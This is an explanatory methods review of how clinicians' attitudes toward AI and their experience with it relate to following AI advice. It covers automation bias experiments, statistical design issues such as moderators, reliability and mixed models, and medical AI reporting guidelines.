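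The evidence that specific attitudes predict better than general ones is weaker. In the same pilot, the wish to use AI was a better predictor than general trust in it. This fits the principle of compatibility, but the outcome was again a rating rather than a decision. The more specific questions that did predict decisions, such as Küper's about trust in the system, were asked after the advice was given. None of the 11 studies is known to have measured both a general and a specific attitude before the advice and compared how well they predicted the same decisions. The explanation is plausible given research outside medicine, but it is largely untested among clinicians using AI.

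The difference between following AI advice and benefiting from it explains one important null result from Yu and colleagues, whose radiologists did better on some X-rays and worse on others. It cannot explain the null result for attitude in the 2023 X-ray experiment, because all the advice there was correct and anyone who followed more of it would have been more accurate.

The tendency of clinicians who already like AI to volunteer probably explains little of the disagreement between studies. It was a problem in Everett and colleagues' trial, where nearly everyone was open to AI at the start. But the intensive care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment were rather unenthusiastic about using an AI system. Opinions also varied considerably in Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, where the wish to use AI averaged 3.35 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.16. Selection would also have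 to be severe to hide a strong link between attitudes and following AI advice. If volunteers' attitudes varied 30% less than those of clinicians in general, a correlation of 0.30 would fall only to about 0.21.

### Three readings of the same evidence

The experiments may have been too crude to detect an effect of attitudes. Physicians in the 2021 X-ray experiment differed somewhat in how often they tended to follow wrong advice. The correlation of 0.12 between decisions by the same radiologist implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in that tendency. If attitude correlated 0.3 with the tendency, radiologists one standard deviation above the average in enthusiasm would follow wrong advice about 10 percentage points more often than those one standard deviation below, a difference that could matter to patients. But with only two wrong suggestions per person, the correlation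 in the data would shrink to about 0.14, and a study of 138 radiologists would fail to detect it more than half the time.

The directions of the results also somewhat support this reading. Enthusiasts in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment chose doses slightly closer to the AI's for both drugs, and the more trusting dermatologists in Küper's study moved slightly further toward the advice. A weak link therefore quite likely exists, but the evidence does not support the strong and consistent link that a score of ten out of 11 suggests.

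The argument that attitudes matter little is that their effects seem small compared with those of other factors. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, clinicians accepted correct recommendations far more often than wrong ones, and no attitude measure had an effect nearly as large. Skill in the task also seems to matter more than attitudes. The GPs who resisted wrong advice stood out for their use of a dermatoscope, and radiologists followed wrong advice less often than physicians with less training in reading X-rays. In Küper's experiment, much greater trust among dermatologists would have barely improved their accuracy.

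This is the most convincing reading for a hospital that wants to know who will follow a particular piece of advice, but it is less convincing as a claim about long-term use. An attitude that barely affects a single decision might still affect whether a doctor opens an optional tool, and most of these experiments showed the advice whether or not participants wanted it.

A third possible explanation is that only experience with the particular tool matters. The best evidence for this comes from hospitals and clinics, where clinicians' use of AI advice has changed by much more than any difference associated with attitudes. Over time, American radiologists rejected far fewer of the blood clots an AI detected, and Kenyan clinicians who received coaching left far fewer red alerts unresolved. Experiments are poorly suited to detecting such learning. Jackson and colleagues report that only two of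 their 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, only one followed decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. General attitudes may look more important than they are when clinicians have had no chance to learn about the tool itself.

The two X-ray experiments provide weak evidence of this kind of learning. Physicians rated correct AI advice without arrows at 4.96 out of 7 in 2021, when they also saw wrong advice, and at 5.28 in 2023, when they did not. Ratings of the same advice with a human label were almost identical in the two years (5.28 and 5.26). Because the two samples had similar attitudes toward AI, Gaube and colleagues suggest that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a human's. However, the experiments took place two years apart with different physicians, and the comparison is of ratings, not decisions.

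Using an AI tool does not seem to be enough on its own to change how much clinicians follow its advice. In the Vienna study, the weight physicians gave the software's advice did not change significantly from the first patient to the 59th, even though each physician spent about three hours with the software. Those physicians could not find out whether its estimates were right, unlike a doctor who can check a sepsis alert at the bedside.

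The word "only" is also too strong. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, an initial wish to use AI was associated with higher stated trust, even though participants received feedback after every case. The American radiologists still differed widely after five years with the same tool. Length of use cannot explain that spread, but their skill, the errors they happened to see, their workload or their attitudes might.

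## How studies should measure and analyse attitudes and experience

Researchers could settle more of these disagreements if they decided in advance what they wanted an attitude score to do. The same answers can play several roles in a study of AI advice:

| Role | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Who took part? | The share of participants who think AI could benefit their patients |
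| Covariate | What is the average effect of AI advice, estimated more precisely? | Adjusting accuracy for attitude |
| Moderator | Does AI advice affect some clinicians more than others? | Comparing its effect on enthusiasts and sceptics |
| Confounder | Could something else explain a link between two variables? | Enthusiasts may both try more AI tools and follow more advice |
| Mediator | How does one variable affect another? | A positive attitude may raise trust in a tool, and so uptake |

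Whether researchers should adjust for attitude when studying how experience affects uptake sometimes depends on which came first, the attitude or the experience. If doctors who already liked AI were more likely to try it, attitude confounds the link between experience and uptake, and researchers should adjust for it. If using AI made doctors like it, attitude is a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

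### What randomising the advice achieves

Suppose that doctors who like AI diagnose 70% of cases correctly without help, doctors who dislike it diagnose 60%, and AI advice adds five percentage points for everyone. If doctors choose whether to use the AI, enthusiasts might make up 80% of those who use it and 20% of those who don't:

accuracy with AI: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 65 = 73%

accuracy without AI: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62%

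The AI would appear to add 11 points, more than twice its real effect. If a computer assigns the advice at random, both groups will on average contain the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, and the expected difference will be the real five points. Researchers therefore don't need to measure attitude to get an unbiased average effect.

Researchers cannot randomly assign doctors' attitudes toward AI or their earlier experience with it. Doctors who like AI may also be younger, less confident or less skilled at the task, and any of these could make them follow more advice. A link between uptake and either attitude or experience is therefore no stronger evidence of cause in a randomised trial than in a survey.

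In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, for example, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US hospital clinicians to treat nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, three without AI and then six with it. An AI model scored each patient separately for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians saw, at random, either all the scores or a "selective prediction" version, which withheld scores likely to be wrong and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

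When clinicians saw wrong predictions, the accuracy of their treatment decisions fell by 9 percentage points among those who had used decision support before and by 12 points among those who hadn't. Experience may not be the reason. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose accuracy fell by 18 points compared with 10 for physicians, made up 31.5% of the inexperienced group but only 16.7% of the experienced group. That alone would produce a gap of:

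(0.315 − 0.167) × (18 − 10) ≈ 1.2 points

So professional role could account for over a third of the three-point difference. But it cannot explain a larger difference found when the AI withheld its wrong predictions. Inexperienced clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment 13 points more often than they had without AI, compared with 2 points for experienced clinicians. The increase was almost the same for physicians (11 points) as for other clinicians (10 points). However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often men. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance because the study was too small for such comparisons.

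### How much precision a covariate adds

Chance can still give one group more enthusiasts than the other, which adds noise to the estimated effect. Adjusting for attitude removes the part of the noise that attitude explains. If attitude correlates r with the outcome within each group, the adjustment reduces the required sample by a share of about r²:

r = 0.08: 0.08² ≈ 0.6%

r = 0.33: 0.33² ≈ 11%

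Adjusting for attitude would therefore reduce the sample a trial needs from 200 clinicians to 199 if attitude were as weakly related to the outcome as it was among the intensive care doctors, or to 178 if the correlation were as high as the one Frank and colleagues found between attitude and stated trust. Attitude has mostly been linked far more weakly to behaviour than to stated trust, so it is likely to be a poor covariate in a study of uptake.

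The US Food and Drug Administration's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) recommends adjusting for the characteristics most strongly associated with the outcome. Adjusting for irrelevant ones may not improve precision and could even reduce it. The guidance also allows adjustment for an earlier measurement of the outcome. In a trial of AI advice, this could be each doctor's accuracy on a few cases completed without AI before the trial begins. If this accuracy had a correlation of 0.6 with later accuracy, adjusting for it would reduce the required sample by 36%. These cases should be separate from the ones used to calculate the benefit of AI, for the same reason that Yu and colleagues split their sample.

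Adjustment needs more care when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a doctor followed the advice. Researchers often analyse such outcomes with odds ratios, and adding a covariate to the model can change an odds ratio even without confounding. In the FDA's invented example, a drug raises the success rate from 33.3% to 80% in one half of patients and from 4% to 25% in the other. The odds ratio is 8.0 in each half but 4.8 overall.

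The same example shows why the choice of scale matters for moderators. The drug's effect is equal in both halves as an odds ratio, but in percentage points it is more than twice as large in the first half (47 compared with 21). If the two halves were enthusiasts and sceptics, two researchers could analyse the same data and one could report that attitude made no difference to the effect of AI while the other reported that it made a large difference. Reporting the percentages for each group avoids this confusion.

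### Why moderators need much larger samples

To test whether attitude is a moderator, researchers have to compare one effect of AI with another. Suppose a trial gives AI advice to half of N clinicians, and half of each group are enthusiasts. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard errors are:

average effect of AI: 2σ / √N

difference in effect between enthusiasts and sceptics: 4σ / √N

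The standard error of the difference between enthusiasts and sceptics is twice that of the average effect, because estimating the difference involves four groups of N/4 people instead of two groups of N/2. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people. If 100 clinicians are enough to detect the average effect, it takes 400 to detect a difference of the same size between enthusiasts and sceptics, and 1,600 if the difference is half as large. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) makes the same calculation.

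*Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found in simulations that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an equally large difference in effect between subgroups. For a difference half that size, the formulas above give a chance of about 11%. So most trials designed to test whether AI helps will find no significant moderator, even if one exists.

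If every clinician works both with and without AI, a study can estimate the effect of AI on each clinician. This makes estimates of the average effect, and of the difference in effect between two groups of clinicians, more precise. But when each group is half the sample, the difference still has twice the standard error of the overall average.

Some guides give smaller multiples. Baranger (2019), in *Interaction analyses*, says that a fourfold sample is enough for an interaction half the size of the main effect, and a sixteenfold sample for one a quarter of the size. The two rules differ only in how they measure size. Baranger uses standardised coefficients, and on that scale a difference between enthusiasts and sceptics equal to the average effect counts as half the size of the main effect.

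These multiples are relative to the average effect, so they are of little use when it is close to zero. If AI advice helped enthusiasts and harmed sceptics by the same amount, there would be no average effect to detect, but a fairly small sample might detect the difference between the two groups. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* therefore bases its recommended sample sizes on whether the moderator is expected to weaken, remove or reverse the effect.

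Researchers sometimes make the serious mistake of testing the effect of AI separately in each subgroup instead of comparing the subgroups directly. Suppose AI helps enthusiasts and sceptics equally, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. The effect then has about a 51% chance of being significant in each half of the sample, so about half the time it will be significant in only one. Brookes and colleagues found that this happened in 7% to 64% of their simulations, depending on the design. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, this error is one reason why so many small studies seem to have found interactions.

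### How unreliable measures hide a link

Random error in either measure makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The size of the reduction depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude × reliability of uptake)

If the true correlation is 0.30, the attitude questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and the measure of uptake has a reliability of 0.5, researchers should expect to observe:

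0.30 × √(0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

The number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the link rises from 85 to nearly 250.

A better questionnaire helps less than one might expect, because the measure of behaviour is often the less reliable of the two. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, a radiologist's responses to two pieces of wrong advice correlated only about 0.12. If that figure is typical, the reliability of a score based on k pieces of wrong advice is:

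reliability = 0.12k / (1 + 0.12(k − 1))

With two pieces of wrong advice, the reliability is only 0.21. It takes about seven to reach 0.5 and 17 to reach 0.7. To find out which clinicians resist wrong advice, researchers should therefore usually add cases before they add questions about AI. But participants get tired in long sessions and make more careless decisions, and they may all stop trusting an AI that is wrong 17 times.

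### Eighty-six doctors or 516 decisions

Nagendran and colleagues tested whether intensive care doctors' enthusiasm for AI correlated with the distance between their doses and the AI's suggestions. The reported p-values are consistent with an analysis that treated every decision as independent. There were 516 decisions, from 86 doctors with six AI-supported patients each. With 516 independent observations, a correlation of −0.078 gives a p-value of 0.077, close to the reported 0.075. With 86, the p-value would be 0.48. The values for vasopressors and attitude fit equally well. The reported correlation of 0.001 between years of experience and fluid does not match its p-value of 0.862, which implies a correlation of about 0.008, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

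A doctor who makes six decisions has the same attitude score for all six, so those decisions are not independent evidence about attitude. If each doctor counts only once, a correlation of −0.08 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.29 to 0.13, more than twice as wide as it would be if all 516 decisions were independent.

Averaging each doctor's six distances would not necessarily leave the correlation at −0.08, however. A single distance depends heavily on the patient and on chance, which hides differences between doctors. Much of that noise cancels out in an average. If a share s of the variation in single distances comes from lasting differences between doctors, then:

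correlation with the six-patient average = −0.08 × √(6 / (1 + 5s))

correlation with the doctor's lasting tendency = −0.08 / √s

| Share of variation due to lasting differences between doctors | Correlation with the six-patient average (95% confidence interval) | Correlation with the doctor's lasting tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.18 (−0.37 to 0.04) | −0.36 |
| 10% | −0.16 (−0.36 to 0.05) | −0.25 |
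| 30% | −0.12 (−0.33 to 0.09) | −0.15 |
| 100% | −0.08 (−0.29 to 0.13) | −0.08 |

*This is a reconstruction from the published statistics, not an analysis of the doctors' actual doses.*

If the share were about 10%, close to the figure from the X-ray experiment, attitude would correlate −0.25 with how far a doctor generally stays from the AI's dose. That would be a moderate link, although it looked negligible in the published analysis. But every interval in the table includes zero, so there may be no link.

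Nagendran and colleagues have posted their data on the repository figshare, so other researchers can calculate the real share. Those researchers should also adjust for differences between patients, because doctors saw different patients with AI advice, and some patients probably produced larger distances than others.

### A model for advice, attitude, clinicians and cases

A mixed model can handle repeated decisions without averaging them. It combines fixed effects, which are the average relationships that researchers want to estimate, with random effects, which allow clinicians and cases to differ from those averages. For a dosing experiment in which every clinician (i) sees some cases (j) with AI advice and others without, it could be:

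distance = β₀ + β₁ advice + β₂ attitude + β₃ (advice × attitude) + uᵢ + vᵢ advice + wⱼ + zⱼ advice + e

Distance is the gap between the clinician's dose and the AI's, even when the clinician did not see the AI's dose. Advice is 1 if the clinician saw the AI's dose and 0 if not. Attitude is measured in standard deviations above or below the average.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Average distance without advice, for a clinician with an average attitude |
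| β₁ | How much advice changes the distance for that clinician |
| β₂ | How much closer to the AI, or further from it, enthusiasts are without advice |
| β₃ | How much more, or less, advice changes the distance for enthusiasts |
| uᵢ | Whether this clinician is generally closer to the AI's doses than others |
| vᵢ | Whether this clinician responds to advice more than attitude would predict |
| wⱼ | Whether doses for this case are generally closer to the AI's |
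| zⱼ | Whether advice has more influence on this case than on others |
| e | Everything else that affects this one decision |

Suppose the four fixed effects for fluid are 200, −60, −5 and −10 ml an hour. A clinician with an average attitude would differ from the AI's dose by 200 ml an hour without advice and 140 ml with it. For a clinician whose attitude is one standard deviation more positive, the differences would be 195 ml and 125 ml. The advice brings the average clinician 60 ml closer to the AI's dose and the more positive clinician 70 ml closer. Only the extra 10 ml (β₃) suggests that clinicians with more positive attitudes respond more to the advice. The 5 ml (β₂) means that they already prescribed slightly more like the AI without advice.

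Nagendran and colleagues analysed only the decisions made with AI advice, so they could not separate these two differences. This model could be fitted to their data, because each doctor also chose doses for other patients without advice.

Researchers often leave out vᵢ, which makes the estimate of β₃ look more certain than it is. Clinicians respond differently to advice for many reasons unrelated to attitude. Without vᵢ, ten decisions by one unusually compliant enthusiast count as ten independent pieces of evidence that enthusiasts are compliant. The case terms matter for a similar reason, because a result based on six patients may not apply to others. If a study is too small to estimate every random effect, the researchers should say which ones they dropped and whether the result changed.

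If clinicians record a first dose, a simpler model can estimate the weight of advice directly:

change in dose = (b₀ + b₁ attitude) × (AI's dose − first dose) + e

Here b₀ is the weight of advice for a clinician with an average attitude, and b₁ is the difference in that weight for each standard deviation of attitude. The model does not divide by the gap between the clinician's first dose and the AI's, so a tiny gap cannot produce an enormous score. It still needs random effects for clinicians and cases.

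### Separating correct from incorrect advice

When a case has a right answer, the statistical model needs separate terms for correct and incorrect advice, each interacting with attitude. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether clinicians who are enthusiastic about AI follow more advice of every kind or are better at judging which advice is correct.

Jabbour and colleagues analysed the two kinds of prediction separately. Among clinicians who saw every AI score, accuracy fell from 62% to 50% where the AI was mostly wrong and rose from 76% to 81% where it was mostly right. The AI made 28 predictions of the first kind and 107 of the second. Weighting the two changes by these numbers gives:

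(107 × 5 − 28 × 12) / 135 ≈ 1.5 points

A study that reported only this average would make the AI look slightly helpful and hide both the gain and the much larger loss. The average also depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers included, and experiments often include far more than a working tool would make. Researchers should therefore report the gain and the loss separately, then calculate the average for a realistic error rate.

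### When to ask about attitudes

Clinicians should answer questions about their attitudes before they see the AI, so that using it cannot change their answers. The FDA guidance likewise defines baseline covariates as information collected before randomisation.

Asking about attitudes beforehand may affect behaviour. A doctor who has just agreed that AI is dangerous may become more suspicious of the advice, or may guess what the study is about and try to act consistently with that answer. Jabbour and colleagues asked their questions at the end and did not tell participants the study's full purpose at the start, to avoid biasing their answers.

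A good compromise is to ask about attitudes in a separate survey a week or two before the experiment, among questions on other subjects. If that is impractical, researchers can randomly assign half the participants to answer before the task and half afterwards. They can test whether answering first changes behaviour and whether doing the task changes the answers. With 200 participants, such a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could rule out strong but not weak priming.

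The timing of questions matters less for past experience than for attitudes, because a study session cannot change what a doctor did before it. But researchers should tell participants not to count the tool used in the study.

### What to ask, and how to score it

A yes-or-no question about experience is not enough. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians, "Have you interacted with a clinical decision support tool before in your clinical practice?" and 78 of the 259 said yes. They call this group "AI-experienced", although the question did not mention AI and many decision support tools are simple rule-based alerts. Some clinicians probably counted those alerts and others didn't.

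A follow-up question asked how often they used such tools, with helpful definitions such as "1–4 times for every 10 patients". Only four of the 78 used them for at least half of their patients, and three said they never did, contradicting their first answer. The experienced group therefore consisted mostly of occasional users, so we can learn little about heavy use by comparing the two groups.

Researchers should ask clinicians separately about their use of AI in private life, for administrative work, and for clinical decisions, and about their use of the tool in the study. For each, they should ask how often clinicians use it and whether it has mostly helped or disappointed them. For the tool in the study, usage logs are better than memory. Researchers should measure knowledge of AI with a separate short test. To measure attitudes, they could use both a general questionnaire and a few questions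 about the kind of advice in the study, then compare which predicts decisions better.

Studies should analyse the full range of attitude scores instead of dividing people at the median. A median split treats someone just above the middle the same as the greatest enthusiast. If attitude follows a normal curve, the split shrinks its correlation with uptake of AI advice by about 20%, so a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.24, and a study needs about 57% more participants to make up for the loss. Splitting also makes it easier to get a significant result by trying different ways to divide the data, as Data Colada points out.

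Researchers can best guard against such searching by specifying the analysis in advance, including the questionnaire, the scoring, the covariates and the expected direction of any moderator. The FDA advises researchers to set out the details of any covariate adjustment before they can see how the groups compare. Jabbour and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and analysis beforehand and labelled the comparison by experience as exploratory. Other researchers can therefore treat the difference between experienced and inexperienced clinicians as a hypothesis to test rather than a finding.

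Careless answers can create false links between questionnaire scores and behaviour, as may have happened in the antidepressant experiment. Jabbour and colleagues noticed 13 people completing the survey unusually quickly at an odd hour, contacted them to check their medical training, and excluded them when none replied. Researchers should set exclusion rules before seeing the results, because excluding people afterwards can also create a false link.

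### Why not to adjust for trust measured afterwards

Clinicians' trust in the AI, if measured after they receive its advice, may be a result of that advice, which is a reason not to adjust for it even though trust affects uptake. The FDA guidance quotes an international standard that warns against adjusting for "covariates measured after randomization because they could be affected by the treatments".

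Suppose researchers randomly add an explanation to an AI's advice, and the explanation has no effect on what doctors do. In both groups, 40% of doctors are naturally trusting and follow 60% of the advice, while the rest follow 30%, so uptake is 42% in each group. Without the explanation, only the naturally trusting doctors say they trust the AI. The explanation leads another 30% of doctors to say so without changing their behaviour. Among doctors who say they trust the AI, uptake is then:

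without the explanation: 60%

with the explanation: (0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 30) / 0.7 ≈ 47%

Doctors who say they do not trust the AI follow 30% of its advice in both groups. Adjusting for trust would therefore make it seem that the explanation led doctors to follow less advice, although it had no effect on anyone's decisions.

Researchers can report trust as an outcome or study it as a mediator. However, randomising the advice does not randomise trust, so a mediation analysis has to assume that no other factor, such as the doctor's confidence or the difficulty of the cases, affects both trust and uptake. Measuring trust after a few practice cases and uptake on later ones would not remove the need for this assumption, but it would ensure that trust is measured before uptake.

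### Showing that a link is too small to matter

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that attitude has no effect. To support the conclusion that it has no meaningful effect, researchers can use an equivalence test. They choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval must fall within those limits.

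Suppose a correlation weaker than 0.2 is too small to matter. For the intensive care doctors' fluid doses, treating all 516 decisions as independent gives a 90% interval of about −0.15 to −0.01, well within ±0.2. Counting each doctor once gives an interval of about −0.25 to 0.10, which extends past −0.2. The data therefore support the claim that attitude makes no important difference only if the analysis ignores that each doctor made several decisions.

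If there is truly no link, a study needs about 210 clinicians for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is weaker than 0.2, and about 850 to show that it is weaker than 0.1. The limit used should depend on the consequences for patients. A hospital deciding whom to train might ignore a correlation of 0.1, but the same correlation could matter for an alert that affects thousands of patients.

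### What reporting guidelines ask for

The main guidelines on AI in medicine recommend that researchers report some of this information, but do not specifically require them to report clinicians' attitudes toward AI. DECIDE-AI, published by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, covers small, early studies in which AI advice affects real patients. It treats the clinicians who use the AI as study participants, because characteristics such as experience can affect how well the AI works. Its checklist includes how researchers recruited and trained these clinicians, the clinicians' baseline characteristics, how much the clinicians used the AI, and when and why they departed from its advice. It also includes learning curves, which show how performance changes with practice.

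The DECIDE-AI checklist omits trust because there was no commonly accepted way to measure it. The experts who developed the checklist discussed trust at length, and Vasey and colleagues stress that the omission reflects a need for more research, not a lack of interest. They also expect trust to change as users gain experience, so a study that collects all its data in the first week may not reflect later use well.

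*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. The new items include what expertise users needed, how the AI's output contributed to decisions and what any analysis of its errors found. The standard checklist already includes a table of baseline characteristics for each group and a clear distinction between planned and exploratory analyses. When a trial randomises patients, that table usually describes the patients, so a report could follow the guideline closely and still contain almost no information about the experience or attitudes of the clinicians who received the advice.

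The FDA guidance is about drug trials and is not binding. It covers adjusting for covariates to estimate the average effect more precisely, and explicitly excludes using baseline characteristics to identify who benefits most. It therefore supports measuring covariates before randomisation and planning the adjustment for them, but helps little in testing whether clinicians who are enthusiastic about AI respond differently to its advice.

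Jabbour and colleagues' questions have weaknesses, but their article is a useful model for reporting. It prints the full questionnaire and gives the answers separately for each randomised group. Of the clinicians who saw all the AI's scores, 33% had used decision support before, compared with 28% of those whose AI withheld some. In the same two groups, 68% and 70% respectively agreed that AI that analyses images and diagnoses disease could benefit their patients. Another table shows how experience was related to age, gender and professional role, which made it possible to check whether role could explain the results.

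Researchers should also report how many clinicians they invited, how they reached them and what they paid, because people who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually interested in it. Nagendran and colleagues used a convenience sample (doctors who were easy to recruit) and acknowledged that it might not represent the profession. If the invitation included one question about AI that people could answer even if they declined to take part, researchers could compare the volunteers' attitudes with those of clinicians who answered but declined.
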